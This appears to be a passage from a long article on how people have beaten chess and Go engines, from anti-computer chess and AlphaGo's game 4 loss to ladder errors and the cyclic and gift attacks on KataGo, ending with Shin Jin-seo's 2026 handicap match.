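| Kasparov–Deep Blue, 1996 | 4 | 2 | Slow squeeze in the last game |
| Kasparov–Deep Blue, 1997 | 2½ | 3½ | Quiet or solid openings |
| Kramnik–Deep Fritz, 2002 | 4 | 4 | Two slow wins, one failed attack |
| Kasparov–X3D Fritz, 2003 | 2 | 2 | One win in a blocked position |

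Sharp play has the worse record in these matches. Levy lost a game with it in 1978, as did Kramnik in 2002. Kasparov won with it in 1989, but he also beat the same program with quiet play. However, Kasparov lost the 1997 match, in which he used anti-computer play more thoroughly than any other reigning champion has.

Tournament results suggest that general chess strength is the larger factor. Grandmasters outscored the programs in all six Harvard Cups between 1989 and 1995, taking 80 of 120 points in the last three. The Aegon tournaments in The Hague, where each person played six different programs, had a much more mixed human field. The early editions drew local players and specialists in beating computers, who did well against the programs of the time. The humans won 84–60 in 1992 and tied 114–114 in 1994, but by 1995 they were behind, even though masters and grandmasters had joined.

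A few individuals did very well. Yona Kosashvili won all six of his games at the 1997 Aegon event, where the fifty people as a group scored just under half. Even if all fifty had decided their games by coin flips, there would have been a better than even chance that someone won all six. Joel Benjamin was the top scorer at the Harvard Cup three times running, with 16 points from 20 games. His record is more suggestive of skill against programs in particular, though he may simply have been the strongest player there.

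Slow play probably helped people who were already about as strong as the program, or stronger, and who were comfortable in such positions. It could turn a level game into a win, as it did for Kramnik in Bahrain, but it could not make up for blunders or a large gap in strength.

### The end of the even matches

By 2005 the best chess programs were much stronger than the best human players. Hydra, a special-purpose machine with 64 processors, beat Michael Adams, then ranked seventh in the world, 5½–½. Critics said Adams had not prepared as well as Kasparov and Kramnik had for their matches against computers. That November, three former world champions lost 8–4 to three programs in Bilbao. The humans' only win was Ruslan Ponomariov's against Fritz on 21 November. It is the last known win by a person against a top program under normal tournament conditions.

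Kramnik, still world champion, played Deep Fritz again in Bonn in late 2006. He had a copy of the program from mid-October, and the developers could make only small updates to its openings during the match. In the first five games he aimed for quiet positions, as the anti-computer approach recommends. He drew four and lost the other by overlooking a checkmate in one move in an even position. Needing a win in the sixth game, he chose a more aggressive opening and lost, so Deep Fritz won the match 4–2. Some commentators thought he had missed a win in the first game, but slow play now mostly earned him draws.

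The change came from programs getting much better at choosing which lines to search and at judging the positions at the end of them, rather than from raw speed. Both improvements make a limited search less harmful, since a program with better judgement may defend against a slow attack before its search reaches the threat. The 2006 version of Fritz examined about eight million positions per second, against Deep Blue's 200 million. In 2009 a phone running Pocket Fritz 4, at fewer than 20,000 positions per second, scored nine wins and a draw in a tournament in Buenos Aires.

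Since 2006, the notable public contests between grandmasters and engines have mostly given the person extra material at the start. They are therefore weak evidence of whether engines still misjudge blocked positions when material is equal, and no major match has tested the engines of 2025 or 2026 on this. Fortresses are harder for any program to judge, because the side with more material may appear to be winning even though it can never break through. But an engine that misjudges a fortress normally allows the weaker side only a draw. To win, the person needs the engine to open the position at the wrong moment, as Rybka did.

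## Playing Go programs before and just after AlphaGo

Slow play, the usual advice against chess programs, was little help against the Go programs that appeared from 2006 on. Sylvain Gelly's MoGo and Rémi Coulom's Crazy Stone relied on Monte Carlo tree search, which uses random trial games. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, trial games alone had produced reasonable moves but no great results, and the breakthrough came when programmers added a search tree.

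Because the program plays every trial game to the end, no search depth cuts off the effects of a slow plan. If a wall of stones will be worth 20 points a hundred moves later, the final scores tend to include those points.

Before AlphaGo, MoGo had beaten a professional on the small 9 by 9 board, but *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go* (Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud, 2013) still rated Go programs far below the best human players.

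### Why random trial games miss the only reply

In an invented example, White attacks a black group with five threats in a row, and each time exactly one of ten plausible replies saves it. A good player finds the replies because each threat leaves only one sensible answer. A program that picks Black's replies at random in its trial games finds all five with probability 0.1^5, or once in 100,000 games. The group dies in all the others, so the program rates it as dead.

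The tree is supposed to correct this by sending more trial games to the replies that do well. But after the correct first reply Black still needs four more, so the group survives in one trial game out of 10,000, compared with none after a wrong reply. That difference is too small to guide the search, and it becomes obvious only near the end of the sequence, which the search rarely reaches. Better-informed trial games don't always help enough. If they pick the right reply 80% of the time, the group still dies in about two-thirds of them (1 − 0.8^5).

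Capturing races cause the same trouble. In a capturing race, two neighbouring groups without eyes can each survive only by capturing the other, and the one with more liberties usually wins. A player can count the liberties, but in a trial game both sides waste moves, so the result is partly luck. In a seki, whoever plays first in the shared space loses their stones. In random play one side sooner or later moves there, so the program's estimate includes a capture that no competent opponent would allow.

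### Huang and Müller's test positions

Fernando and Müller point out in *Analyzing Simulations in Monte Carlo Tree Search for the Game of Go* (2013) that trial games do the job that the evaluation formula does in a chess program. A mistake that most of the trial games share therefore becomes a mistake in the program's judgement. In *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods in Computer Go* (2013), Huang and Müller measured how ten leading programs handled two kinds of position on the 9 by 9 board, giving them from 1,000 to 128,000 trial games per position and doubling the number at each step.

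Fifteen of the positions were lost for Black because White had two groups that were safe but not yet solid. Any competent player could make two eyes for each group, but the groups often died in trial games. If each group survives 60% of the time, both survive only 36% of the time, so a program playing Black estimates its chance of winning at about 64% even though the game is lost.

This had happened in a real game in Barcelona in 2010, when the professional Ping-Chiang Chou, playing White against a version of the program Fuego, built two such groups. Chou considered the game decided by move 12, but Fuego kept estimating its chances at close to 50% for another thirty moves before losing.

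Of the seven programs that could report their estimate of Black's winning chances, most gave Black more than 50% in over half of the 15 positions. Fuego's estimate never fell to 30% or below, even with 128,000 trial games. Huang and Müller also made two easier versions of each position by adding stones until one of the white groups was solid. Search could often solve these, since only one group was still in doubt.

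The other 33 positions involved a seki, and the program had to find a winning move for White. Fuego, whose trial games contained no rules for seki, failed about half of them. Zen, Steenvreter, The Many Faces of Go and Crazy Stone all had a lot of Go knowledge built into their trial games. At their best, Zen and Steenvreter solved all 33 positions, The Many Faces of Go solved 32 and Crazy Stone solved 30. Running more trial games helped only slightly, except for Aya, which went from solving 27 positions to 32.

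Huang and Müller tuned the two-group positions so that Fuego's search could settle one group but not two, so its poor score on them is partly a result of the test design. The tests also did not directly cover capturing races, which the researchers left for later work. They do show that the weakness depended on the program, since Zen, which played slow and well-informed trial games, solved most of the two-group positions as well.

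### How the advice for chess turned around

Huang and Müller listed these weaknesses for programmers, but players could use the list too. Players facing chess programs avoided tactics and kept the position quiet, but against a Go program built on trial games, it made sense to start fights, preferably several at once, and to look for sequences with only one correct reply at every step. A player could also leave groups safe without making them solid and use the saved moves elsewhere, while the program's evaluation still assumed it would kill one of them.

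The reversal comes more from the search method than from the game. Huang and Müller cite work by Ramanujan and Selman that found this kind of tree search can also miss narrow tactical traps in chess, which alpha-beta programs rarely miss.

Tactical play still requires the person to find the narrow sequence first, so starting three fights doesn't help someone who reads fights badly. Professionals didn't need the advice against programs much weaker than they were. It probably mattered most to amateurs about as strong as the program, who had to know which program they were facing because a plan based on seki would have worked far better on Fuego than on Zen.

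### Lee Sedol's win against AlphaGo

AlphaGo, which added neural networks to the trial games, was much stronger than these programs. In March 2016 it played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, and won the first three. Lee played White in the fourth game, on 13 March. AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half, according to American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016).

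On move 78 Lee played a wedge, a stone placed between two enemy stones to split them, and AlphaGo answered with a mistake. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said on Twitter that the value network had estimated AlphaGo's chance of winning at about 70% at move 79 and that the figure "dived on move 87", according to WFDD's *After three losses master go player scores win against computer*. AlphaGo therefore made four moves, from 79 to 85, based on a badly wrong estimate.

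AlphaGo never recovered, and resigned after 180 moves. *AlphaGo AI wins contest against Go world champion Lee Sedol* (Physics Today, 2016) credits Lee with avoiding major mistakes and taking advantage of the program's poor moves. Programs of this type often play badly for a while after falling into a trap, probably because they choose the move with the highest estimated chance of winning. When every ordinary move seems to lose, that may be a move that works only if the opponent misses an obvious reply, and a professional won't miss it.

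Commentators admired Lee Sedol's wedge at move 78 of game 4, and the professional Michael Redmond called it brilliant. The same day, amateurs in a forum thread, *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (2016), asked whether it would have worked against the best answer. One argued that if it wouldn't, AlphaGo had a real flaw, because this kind of wedge is a basic technique. *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), from the analysis service AI Sensei, supports their doubts, reporting that KataGo, a later engine, would have kept a comfortable lead after the move.

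Lee Sedol's win over AlphaGo did not give him a repeatable way to beat it. His wedge at move 78 depended on the moves before it, and without a copy of the program to practise against, he could not return to that position to see whether AlphaGo would go wrong again. DeepMind had also kept improving the program since it first beat a professional in October 2015.

After the win, Lee thought AlphaGo had more difficulty with Black and reacted badly to unexpected moves, according to the German broadcaster DW. The difficulty with Black may have had more to do with the rules than with AlphaGo, because White receives extra points, usually 7.5, for moving second. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes games between an engine and a copy of it that searched half as much. The engine that searched more won 80–90% of its games with White but only 55–75% with Black, so the bonus seems to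 favour White when both sides are very strong.

The second weakness is too vague to plan around, since a player still has to find the particular move that the program misjudges. Lee had one game left in which to find one. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) describes that game as close until the very end, but Lee resigned after 280 moves and lost the match 4–1. People have since beaten KataGo with the cyclic attack, although AI Sensei called Lee's win in game 4 probably mankind's last victory against the machines.

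### Why early neural engines misjudged ladders

After AlphaGo, programmers built engines that dropped the trial games and learned only from self-play. Two of the best known were Leela Zero, which volunteers trained on their own computers, and Facebook's ELF OpenGo. Both were very strong but had trouble with ladders, one of the first tactics beginners learn.

A ladder begins when a stone has only one liberty left. The defender extends it and gains a second liberty, the attacker fills one of the two, and the same situation arises one step further along the diagonal. At the edge of the board the defender runs out of room and loses the whole chain. If another of the defender's stones, called a "ladder breaker", stands on the path, the chain connects to it and escapes, leaving the attacker with a long line of weak stones. A person can see which will happen by tracing the diagonal, while a program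 that searches move by move may have to follow about 60 moves.

Tian and colleagues collected 100 positions with ladders from their engine's games on a public server and tested the engine on them throughout training. Its performance rose and fell, and it was still making mistakes late in training. Increasing the search from 1,600 to 6,400 positions per move reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. The researchers suspect that networks of this type memorise particular ladders because their structure is badly suited to learning the general rule.

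Leela Zero's network is convolutional, so each layer combines information only from neighbouring points. A small version, with five blocks of two such layers, carries information roughly eleven points across the board before its final layers, but a ladder can run for eighteen points.

Self-play did little to correct mistakes in reading ladders. A player in the forum thread *Leela Zero Stuck* (2018) suggested that a small network does not learn to avoid a bad ladder if its opponent, a copy of itself, cannot read the ladder either. Another noted that Leela Zero had learned to place stones in a ladder's path without checking whether they broke the ladder.

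### Testing Leela Zero on a broken ladder

In March 2020 xela, an Australian amateur, published a more careful test, *How LZ reads out ladders*, on the Go forum Life in 19x19. Seven Leela Zero networks of different sizes each analysed four positions, with 2,000 visits per position. In one position White could start a ladder, but it failed because of black stones in the far corner, so the right choice was to play something else.

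| Network size | Policy network's probability for the bad ladder move | Visits to it, out of 2,000 | Chose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 blocks (earlier) | 29% | 239 | No |
| 5 blocks (later) | 57% | 494 | No |
| 6 blocks | 54% | 494 | No |
| 10 blocks | 47% | 1,852 | Yes |
| 15 blocks | 93% | 1,983 | Yes |
| 20 blocks | 82% | 1,943 | Yes |
| 40 blocks | 3% | 4 | No |

The three middle-sized networks did worse than the smaller ones. The 10-block network gave Black's escape a probability of only 6%, so the search spent just 34 visits on it. The search followed the ladder partway, estimated White's winning chances at 79%, and moved on to other lines before reaching the stones that broke the ladder. With the later 5-block network, the search spent more visits on the ladder and reached the point where it failed. The distance over which a network can carry information can't alone explain this, since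 10 blocks are already enough to carry it across the board.

More search did not always help, either. In another position, White had a ladder that worked. The earlier 5-block network missed it at 2,000 visits. When xela let the search run to a million visits, it spent about 968,000 of them on a worse move and fewer than 14,000 on the ladder.

The 40-block network got all four positions right, but all four came from the same opening pattern. One reader, posting as Uberdude, proposed shifting the distant stones one point at a time to find out whether the network was evaluating the ladder or had just learned that stones in that corner usually break it.

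Another reader, ez4u, found a weakness in a slightly later Leela Zero network. White had started a ladder that worked, and Black placed a stone on its path, threatening to rescue the trapped stone. Leela Zero, playing White, should have captured the trapped stone, but it answered near the new one without repairing the ladder. In 1.3 million visits, its search tried Black's rescue only three times. Once ez4u played the rescue on the board, Leela Zero lowered its estimate of White's chances within 2,000 visits. A 15-block KataGo network handled the same situation in 252 visits.

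Exploiting an engine's mistakes in ladders is close to a plan that a person could carry out. The player starts or allows a ladder, plays a ladder breaker that also does something useful elsewhere, and pulls out the laddered stone if the engine replies in the wrong place. This needs no long calculation, and a player can rehearse it at home.

### How much ladders helped people win

Professionals gained from ladders, but not enough to win. When ELF OpenGo beat four of them 20–0, its estimated chance of winning dropped suddenly in some games, which Tian and colleagues attribute to weaknesses such as "ladder exploitation". The professionals had unlimited time and the engine had 50 seconds per move, but they still could not hold their advantage to the end, because an engine that is far stronger in the rest of the game can recover from one serious mistake.

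Leela Zero's results on the online server Fox are similar. Uberdude ran it there with about 5,000 visits per move, and it won every game in his first summary, including those against players ranked 7-dan. He writes in *LeelaZero adventures on Fox* that he didn't correct its moves but gave it more time when it seemed about to blunder a ladder, so the record slightly overstates its strength. He gave it the same help in a two-stone handicap game against FineArt, a stronger engine.

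Wang and colleagues point to the same limit when they compare ladders with the cyclic attack, which consistently gives the attacker a winning advantage and works on top engines even with very deep search. They also mention mirror Go, in which a player copies each of the opponent's moves on the opposite side of the board. It requires no reading ahead and occasionally beats an engine, but over a long game the engine usually finds a good move that also happens to break the symmetry.

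KataGo's developer added ordinary code that works out ladders and passes the result to the network as part of its input. Wang and colleagues consider the problem solved, but it had not disappeared entirely. In *KataGo Ladder Blindness*, a player posting as sunshower described a position from a game against Leela Zero in which KataGo relied on a ladder that did not work. Newer networks chose the same line even with many visits, and their estimates changed only when it was too late. sunshower had waited several months before posting to see whether further training would fix the mistake, but it had not.

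## Carrying out the cyclic attack on Go engines by hand

Strong engines lose points to ladders but seldom lose whole games to them. In 2022 Wang and colleagues found the cyclic attack, in which the attacker lures an engine into building a ring of stones and then captures the ring. The attack beat KataGo almost every time, and one of the researchers, the amateur Kellin Pelrine, learned to play it without a computer's help.

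### How a program found the attack and a person learned it

The adversary started with a random network and played against frozen copies of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, since learning from KataGo's would have taught it to play like KataGo. During its search it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Whenever it was winning often enough, the researchers switched to a later version of KataGo or let KataGo search more.

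The adversary first learned the passing trick described earlier. The researchers blocked that, and after about 220 million training steps the adversary was regularly capturing large groups that had run short of liberties, only some of which were rings. By about 270 million steps it was mostly building rings, but it took nearly 500 million to start beating KataGo consistently when KataGo was searching. According to the project's page *Cyclic attack*, the final version won 72% of its games even against KataGo at ten million visits per move, a setting that takes over an hour per move on a good home computer.

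KataGo's developer, David Wu, already knew that engines misjudged such rings. Wu recalls in RobertJasiek's forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* that he found the same errors in Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo in about 2020 or 2021. But large rings rarely occur in ordinary games, and nobody knew of a reliable way to produce one.

Pelrine studied the adversary's game records and then tried the attack himself. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, puts him at about 6-dan amateur when he was active and compares that to an international master in chess. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* quotes him as saying the attack is "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn.

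### The attack, stage by stage

The attacker first places a small group in an area that the engine controls or soon will. The LessWrong post recommends giving this inner group just enough room to make two eyes. The adversary often used a square of four stones, which a person would consider dead, and that worked too. The inner group only has to survive until the attacker captures the ring. If the engine captures the inner group first, the ring usually gains space for eyes. KataGo makes no mistake at this stage and is ahead. In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, its estimated chance of winning passed 90% before move 10.

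Next, the attacker lets the engine surround the inner group. Enclosing a weak group is normal play, so the engine builds most of the ring itself. If the ring has a gap, the attacker can give the engine a reason to connect there. Closing the ring may even be the best move on the board. KataGo's mistake comes afterwards, when it rates the ring as far safer than it is.

The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside. The surrounding stones can be thinly spread and don't need eyes, as long as they keep the ring from connecting to safe stones. KataGo often leaves them alone, and Wang and colleagues suspect this is because it is already so strong in that part of the board. Meanwhile, the attacker has to collect enough points elsewhere for the capture to decide the game.

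After that the attacker fills the ring's liberties one at a time. A person would defend, but KataGo often plays small, safe moves elsewhere, as engines do when they are far ahead. Sometimes it makes a threat that the attacker has to answer. Engadget calls the attacker's moves in other areas a distraction. KataGo has no attention to divert, but these moves give it options that it rates above a defence it evaluates as unnecessary.

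The engine can still save the ring by making two eyes, by connecting it to a safe group, or by capturing some of the stones around or inside it. The attacker tries to give the groups outside the ring plenty of liberties, so that the engine's last chance to save the ring comes long before the capture and its search has to look further ahead to find the capture. Suppose the ring is in a capturing race with one of these outer groups and they share no liberties. If the outer group has three liberties, the engine can wait until the ring is also down to three and still capture first, provided it is the engine's turn. If the outer group has six, the engine has to act when the ring has six. If it plays elsewhere at that moment, the ring is captured 6 plies later in the first case and 12 in the second.

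The adversary seems to have learned this as well. Pelrine reviewed 25 of its wins against KataGo at low search and 25 at ten million visits, and counted the moves between KataGo's last chance to save the ring and the ring's capture. The average was 6.4 moves at low search and 8.4 at ten million visits.

### A win over KataGo at 100,000 visits

Wang and colleagues publish four positions from one of Pelrine's games against KataGo, which played Black and examined 100,000 positions per move.

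By move 36 Pelrine had established his inner group in the upper right, towards the middle of the board. By move 95 he had arranged the stones around it so that KataGo's best move was to fill the gap in its ring, so a simple rule against forming rings would have made KataGo play a worse move here.

By move 122 Pelrine had surrounded the ring, but he still had to capture it before KataGo found a defence. KataGo had 44 more turns, at 100,000 visits each, to rescue the ring or make up for its loss. It resigned at move 210, when none of Black's stones in the upper right could escape.

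His game against Leela Zero at the same number of visits was riskier. At move 95 he passed up a safe connecting move to surround the ring sooner. By move 156 the ring could not escape, but Leela Zero could still have saved it by capturing one of the groups around it. It didn't, and resigned on move 199.

### Why the ring looks safe to the engine

KataGo's network, like Leela Zero's, was convolutional and passed information between neighbouring points. In comments under the LessWrong post, Wu suggests that the network counts liberties by passing running totals along a chain of stones. For example, a stone that receives a count of three from the east adds one liberty of its own and passes four to the west. In a chain without a loop, each liberty enters the total once. In a ring, the totals can travel all the way round and add the same liberties again, so the network might count eight or twelve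 liberties when there are only four.

Good evidence indicates that the closed ring causes the error. KataGo makes the error when a group surrounds other stones and links back to itself, but not when the group surrounds the same stones and leaves a gap. Wang and colleagues found positions in which changing the colour of one stone broke the ring without altering the best move or who was winning, yet the evaluations of many KataGo versions changed dramatically. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, cause no trouble because a few network layers are enough to cover the whole shape. Wu estimates that large rings that are not already safe for some other reason occur in fewer than 0.1% of normal games, so training does little to push the network towards a more complicated way of counting.

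Wu was more than 70% confident that this was broadly right. RobertJasiek objected that it was guesswork about a black box, and Wu agreed that he hadn't proven it.

The error's consistency matters more to a player than its cause. In the Online Go Server forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, Wu advises players to think of the error as a misjudgement rather than a weakness. KataGo rates the ring as more alive than it is, whichever side owns it, and plays accordingly. A player who knows this can work out what KataGo is likely to do in a position nobody has tried.

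More search corrects the error only some of the time. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo, at about 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to save the ring. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of them. But the adversary learned to set deeper traps when it trained against KataGo with more search. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits, it still chose a losing move even with a billion visits.

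### How the attack goes wrong

The adversary also lost some games, and Pelrine examined ten of them. In four, it could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn, but it delayed and KataGo saved the ring. One reason was that the adversary's predictions of KataGo's replies didn't account for KataGo's search, so they wrongly showed KataGo failing to defend. A person can make the same mistake by assuming the engine will keep missing the threat until the ring is captured.

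In the other six games, KataGo broke out by capturing some of the surrounding stones or by connecting the ring to another group. It may not have detected the danger, because the same moves would have been sensible ways to finish a game it was winning. So even if the engine has misjudged the ring, the attacker can't leave a weak point in the surrounding stones that the engine might attack for another reason.

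Pelrine has also failed by falling too far behind on the rest of the board. The attacker gives up a lot of territory while building the trap, and a successful capture doesn't always make up for the loss.

### Pelrine's results

The project's *Human games* page reports Pelrine's results in games he played without computer help. The paper adds two games in which the engine had smaller handicaps.

| Opponent | Conditions | Pelrine's result |
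|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 100,000 visits, a network that Wu trained for a tournament | Won the published game |
| Leela Zero | 100,000 visits | Won the published game |
| Leela Zero | 4,096 visits | Won 6 of 9 |
| JBXKata005 | Normal play on the KGS server, no handicap | Won 14 of 15 |
| JBXKata005 | Three, five and nine handicap stones for the engine | Won at all three handicaps |

JBXKata005, a customised KataGo run by someone unconnected with the researchers, was the strongest bot available on KGS at the time. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against it, far too many to put down to luck. In the game he lost, he captured the ring as planned, but JBXKata005 still had enough points left to win.

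The two wins at 100,000 visits are weaker evidence of reliability, because neither *Human games* nor the paper gives the number of attempts. The attack won six of nine games against Leela Zero, which was playing at far fewer visits. This suggests that the attack was harder to carry out against Leela Zero than against JBXKata005, though nine games is a small sample.

In the nine-stone game, the engine's extra stones surrounded Pelrine's inner group from the start. This made the group harder to set up, but he had it in place by move 38. By move 141 he had surrounded the ring, but with so many gaps that the engine could easily have made the ring live or captured important stones. It did neither, and resigned on move 227.

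Others have also used the attack. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) mentions wins over Sai, an open-source engine, and Tencent's Fine Art. In a comment under the LessWrong post, one of the researchers says that a player on the Chinese video site Bilibili appears to have beaten several versions of KataGo while giving it nine stones.

A player ranked 5 kyu, a middling amateur level, also reported success, according to a post in RobertJasiek's thread. If the report is accurate, the attack may not require a player as strong as Pelrine, but the only evidence given is the player's own account. Brief reports of such wins rarely give the visit count or the number of failed attempts.

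### A novice against the adversary

Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a novice at Go, played two games against the adversary and won both, by 36.5 points with Black and 65.5 points with White. He also beat the earlier adversary, which relied on the passing trick, by 253.5 and 314.5 points.

The test put the adversary at a slight disadvantage because it predicted its human opponent's replies as though he were KataGo. The researchers doubt that a better model of him would have changed the result. They also ran the cyclic adversary on KGS for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and earned a novice rank of about 17 kyu.

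A person who copies the adversary's plan can improve on it by playing well on the rest of the board, which may be why Pelrine could win after giving the engine a nine-stone handicap.

### KataGo's repairs from December 2022

Wu began repairing KataGo in December 2022. He spent several hours picking positions from the adversary's games and adding variants by hand. About 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games then started from these positions and variants. The variants gave the same ring different numbers of liberties or eyes, because a network that learned only that rings die would make new mistakes. A ring can live where an ordinary group would die. An empty point normally counts as an eye only if the stones around it are all connected, but in a ring, those stones may connect by going around it.

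The network learned the end of the attack first. In February 2023 Wu wrote in RobertJasiek's thread that most of the improvement was in positions close to the capture. A player who made the capture unavoidable much earlier could probably still win. He wrote in *Potential rank inflation on OGS* that the network has to learn that the last positions before the capture are lost, and only then can it learn to avoid the positions that lead to them. In one test position, the policy network's probability for the correct move rose from 2% to 7.8% over three successive networks. For a while the training also overshot, and KataGo rated some rings as dead that should have lived.

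By May 2023 the original adversary could no longer beat KataGo when KataGo was searching, and it lost all 400 games in one test. The researchers then trained it further against the repaired networks, after which it won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 at 100,000. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* similarly reports that another retrained adversary won 65% of its games at 4,096 visits against the strongest network of December 2023.

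Pelrine then learned to carry out this newer version by hand. *Positional adversarial training*, another of the project's pages, describes his win over the December 2023 network at 512 visits, in a game dated 19 May 2024. It took him more than 20 attempts. In many of the failed attempts he completed all but the last step, but KataGo detected the danger in time.

Pelrine played Black in the game he won. By move 47 he had outlined the inner group, and by move 249 he had surrounded the ring. On move 277 he threatened to cut off a "tail" of white stones attached to the ring. The move was valuable in itself and also took away one of the ring's liberties. If KataGo had connected the tail, the whole ring would have died. It avoided this by playing elsewhere, and Pelrine captured the tail on move 279. KataGo had one more chance to save the ring by capturing part of the inner group, which would have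 left it well ahead. It played elsewhere again, Pelrine filled another liberty, and the ring was lost.

Pelrine suspects that the last threat has to look like an ordinary good move unrelated to the ring. He had not needed to disguise the attack this carefully against JBXKata005, so the repair made it much harder for a person, though not impossible.

He then copied a later adversary that made bigger rings, and on 4 July 2024 he beat the same network at 4,096 visits on only his third try. This time he aimed for a large ring with one eye, and plenty of liberties for the groups around it. The adversary's games showed that the eye was not necessary, but an eye had helped in some earlier attacks.

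KataGo nearly saved its ring. On move 142 it gave the ring an eye, which was odd because there were still points to take elsewhere, and on moves 172 and 180 it threatened to break out. Pelrine walled the ring in by move 191. On move 232 KataGo could still have attacked his upper-left group and forced a seki with it, which would have given KataGo enough time to capture another of the groups around the ring. It did not, and it lost the ring on move 253.

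The win at 4,096 visits took far fewer attempts than the one at 512, so the number of visits alone is not enough to judge how hard an engine is to beat. The shape of the ring made a big difference, although some of the improvement may be due to practice.

### The gift attack

The "gift" attack, described earlier, exploits the other weakness in the December 2023 network and does not involve rings. KataGo gives away two stones, and the ban on repeated positions stops it from recapturing. The attacker sets up the position so that the gift brings a dead group back to life.

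Pelrine managed this by hand as well, in a game dated 10 March 2024. He prepared three places where KataGo might offer a gift, and pushed into its territory so that each gift would be worth a lot of points. He also avoided giving KataGo any threats, because it could use a threat elsewhere to force a reply and then recapture without repeating an earlier board position. So he turned down the first gift, on move 177, while KataGo was threatening to capture four of his stones. He accepted gifts on moves 193 and 215, both of which revived groups that should have been dead, and KataGo resigned soon after.

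KataGo was playing at one visit per move, so it hardly searched. Pelrine also tried the attack several times at 256 and 512 visits. He got the position he wanted, but KataGo never offered the stones. The trained adversary usually won at 512 visits, so the weakness was still there.

His explanation is that the moves elsewhere on the board must be neither too valuable nor too unimportant. If they are too valuable, KataGo plays one of them instead, and if they are too unimportant, it searches the local area more thoroughly and finds what is wrong with the gift. A person would have to judge that balance more precisely as the number of visits rises.

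In February 2024 Wu added positions from the gift attack and the newer cyclic attack to KataGo's training. Three months later the researchers tested KataGo's strongest network again, and the adversary with the bigger rings won 56% of its games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine used the December 2023 network for his July game to compare the difficulty with his earlier attempts. That game therefore doesn't show whether a person could beat the newer network.

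The researchers also tried a more systematic repair by training their own copy of KataGo for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo learned to resist the latest adversary, and then the adversary learned to beat the improved KataGo. The last adversary still won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits. Every adversary in the series attacked a ring, and their attacks were similar enough that a person would find them all about equally easy to defend against.

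### An engine with a different kind of network

If neighbour-to-neighbour counting is the only cause, a different kind of network might not have the problem. A vision transformer, a design borrowed from image recognition, lets every part of the board exchange information with every other part within a single layer. In early 2023 Wu did not know of anyone who had tried one in Go and was unsure whether it would have the same weakness.

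The researchers trained such an engine by self-play. *Vision transformer*, the project's page about it, estimates its rating at 3877 with 32,768 visits, comparable to the strongest professionals. With 65,536 visits, the engine beat the 7-dan professional Yilun Yang in their only game and split two games with the 4-dan professional Ryan Li. Li won the first after the engine mishandled a complicated corner opening that had also troubled earlier engines. He agreed to avoid that opening in the second game and lost by four points.

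Pelrine beat this engine too, at the same 65,536 visits. Playing White, he built a square inner group by move 56, then worked on giving his outer groups many liberties. From about move 176 he filled the ring's liberties and forced the engine to make the last connections in it. After move 208 the engine could no longer save itself, and it resigned on move 244. The page shows only this one game, so it isn't clear how often he could repeat the win. A version of the adversary that the researchers retrained to beat this engine won 78% of its games.

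The convolutional design therefore can't be the only cause of the weakness, even if Wu was right about how it arises in KataGo. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* presents self-play training as the most likely remaining explanation, since an engine that plays only against copies of itself may never learn to judge rings correctly.

### Attempts since 2024

Pelrine's game of 4 July 2024 appears to be the most recent published win by hand against a repaired KataGo network. Nobody seems to have published a game from 2025 or 2026 in which a person tried the cyclic attack or the gift attack on a newer one. Because Pelrine's third attempt at 4,096 visits succeeded, the project's page suggests that people could win at higher settings too, but this refers to the December 2023 network, before Wu added the newer positions to the training. The South Korean professional Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo 2–1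 in July 2026, but he started with a two-stone handicap and apparently did not use the cyclic attack.

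## Holding a head start against a stronger engine

Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo in July 2026 with a two-stone handicap. The stones put him about 18 points ahead before the engine had moved, so he could lose part of that lead during the game and still win. Pelrine, by contrast, gave an engine nine handicap stones and beat it.

### What a handicap measures

KataGo would win practically every even game against a person, so handicap games are a better way to measure the gap between them. If each side wins about half the games when the weaker player starts with two extra stones, the players are two stones apart.

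Nate Morse, an American Go teacher whom Lantz interviewed in *Go Lives*, explains where the 18 points come from. Moving first in an even game is worth about half a turn, and White usually gets 7.5 extra points to make up for it. A two-stone handicap is like Black moving, White passing and Black moving again, with White getting only half a point in return, so Black starts one and a half turns ahead. Morse also thinks KataGo is within one stone, about 14 points, of perfect play, though nobody can check that.

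The gap also depends on the playing conditions. Morse estimates that Tencent's engine FineArt wins about 90% of the casual online games in which it gives professionals two stones and the pace is one minute per move. Some professionals have lost to KataGo even with a four-stone head start, according to Seoul Shinmun's *역시 ‘신공지능’! 최강 바둑 인공지능 꺾었다* (2026).

A player with a head start should often choose a simple position over a slightly better one. Suppose a player with 120 moves left loses an average of 0.05 points on an easy move and 0.4 on a difficult one. If 50 of the moves are difficult, the player loses 23.5 points in total, more than the head start. If only 20 are difficult, the total is 13 points, so the player can give up another three or four points to simplify and still win. Chess players with extra material simplify by trading pieces, although the usual advice for even games against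 engines was to keep pieces on the board.

### The conditions in Seoul

Shin played KataGo on 17, 19 and 21 July 2026. He chose a two-stone head start because he thought he could not win an even game and would be the favourite with three stones, according to Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. He had never beaten a similarly strong engine with two stones in practice, according to IBTimes Australia's *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*.

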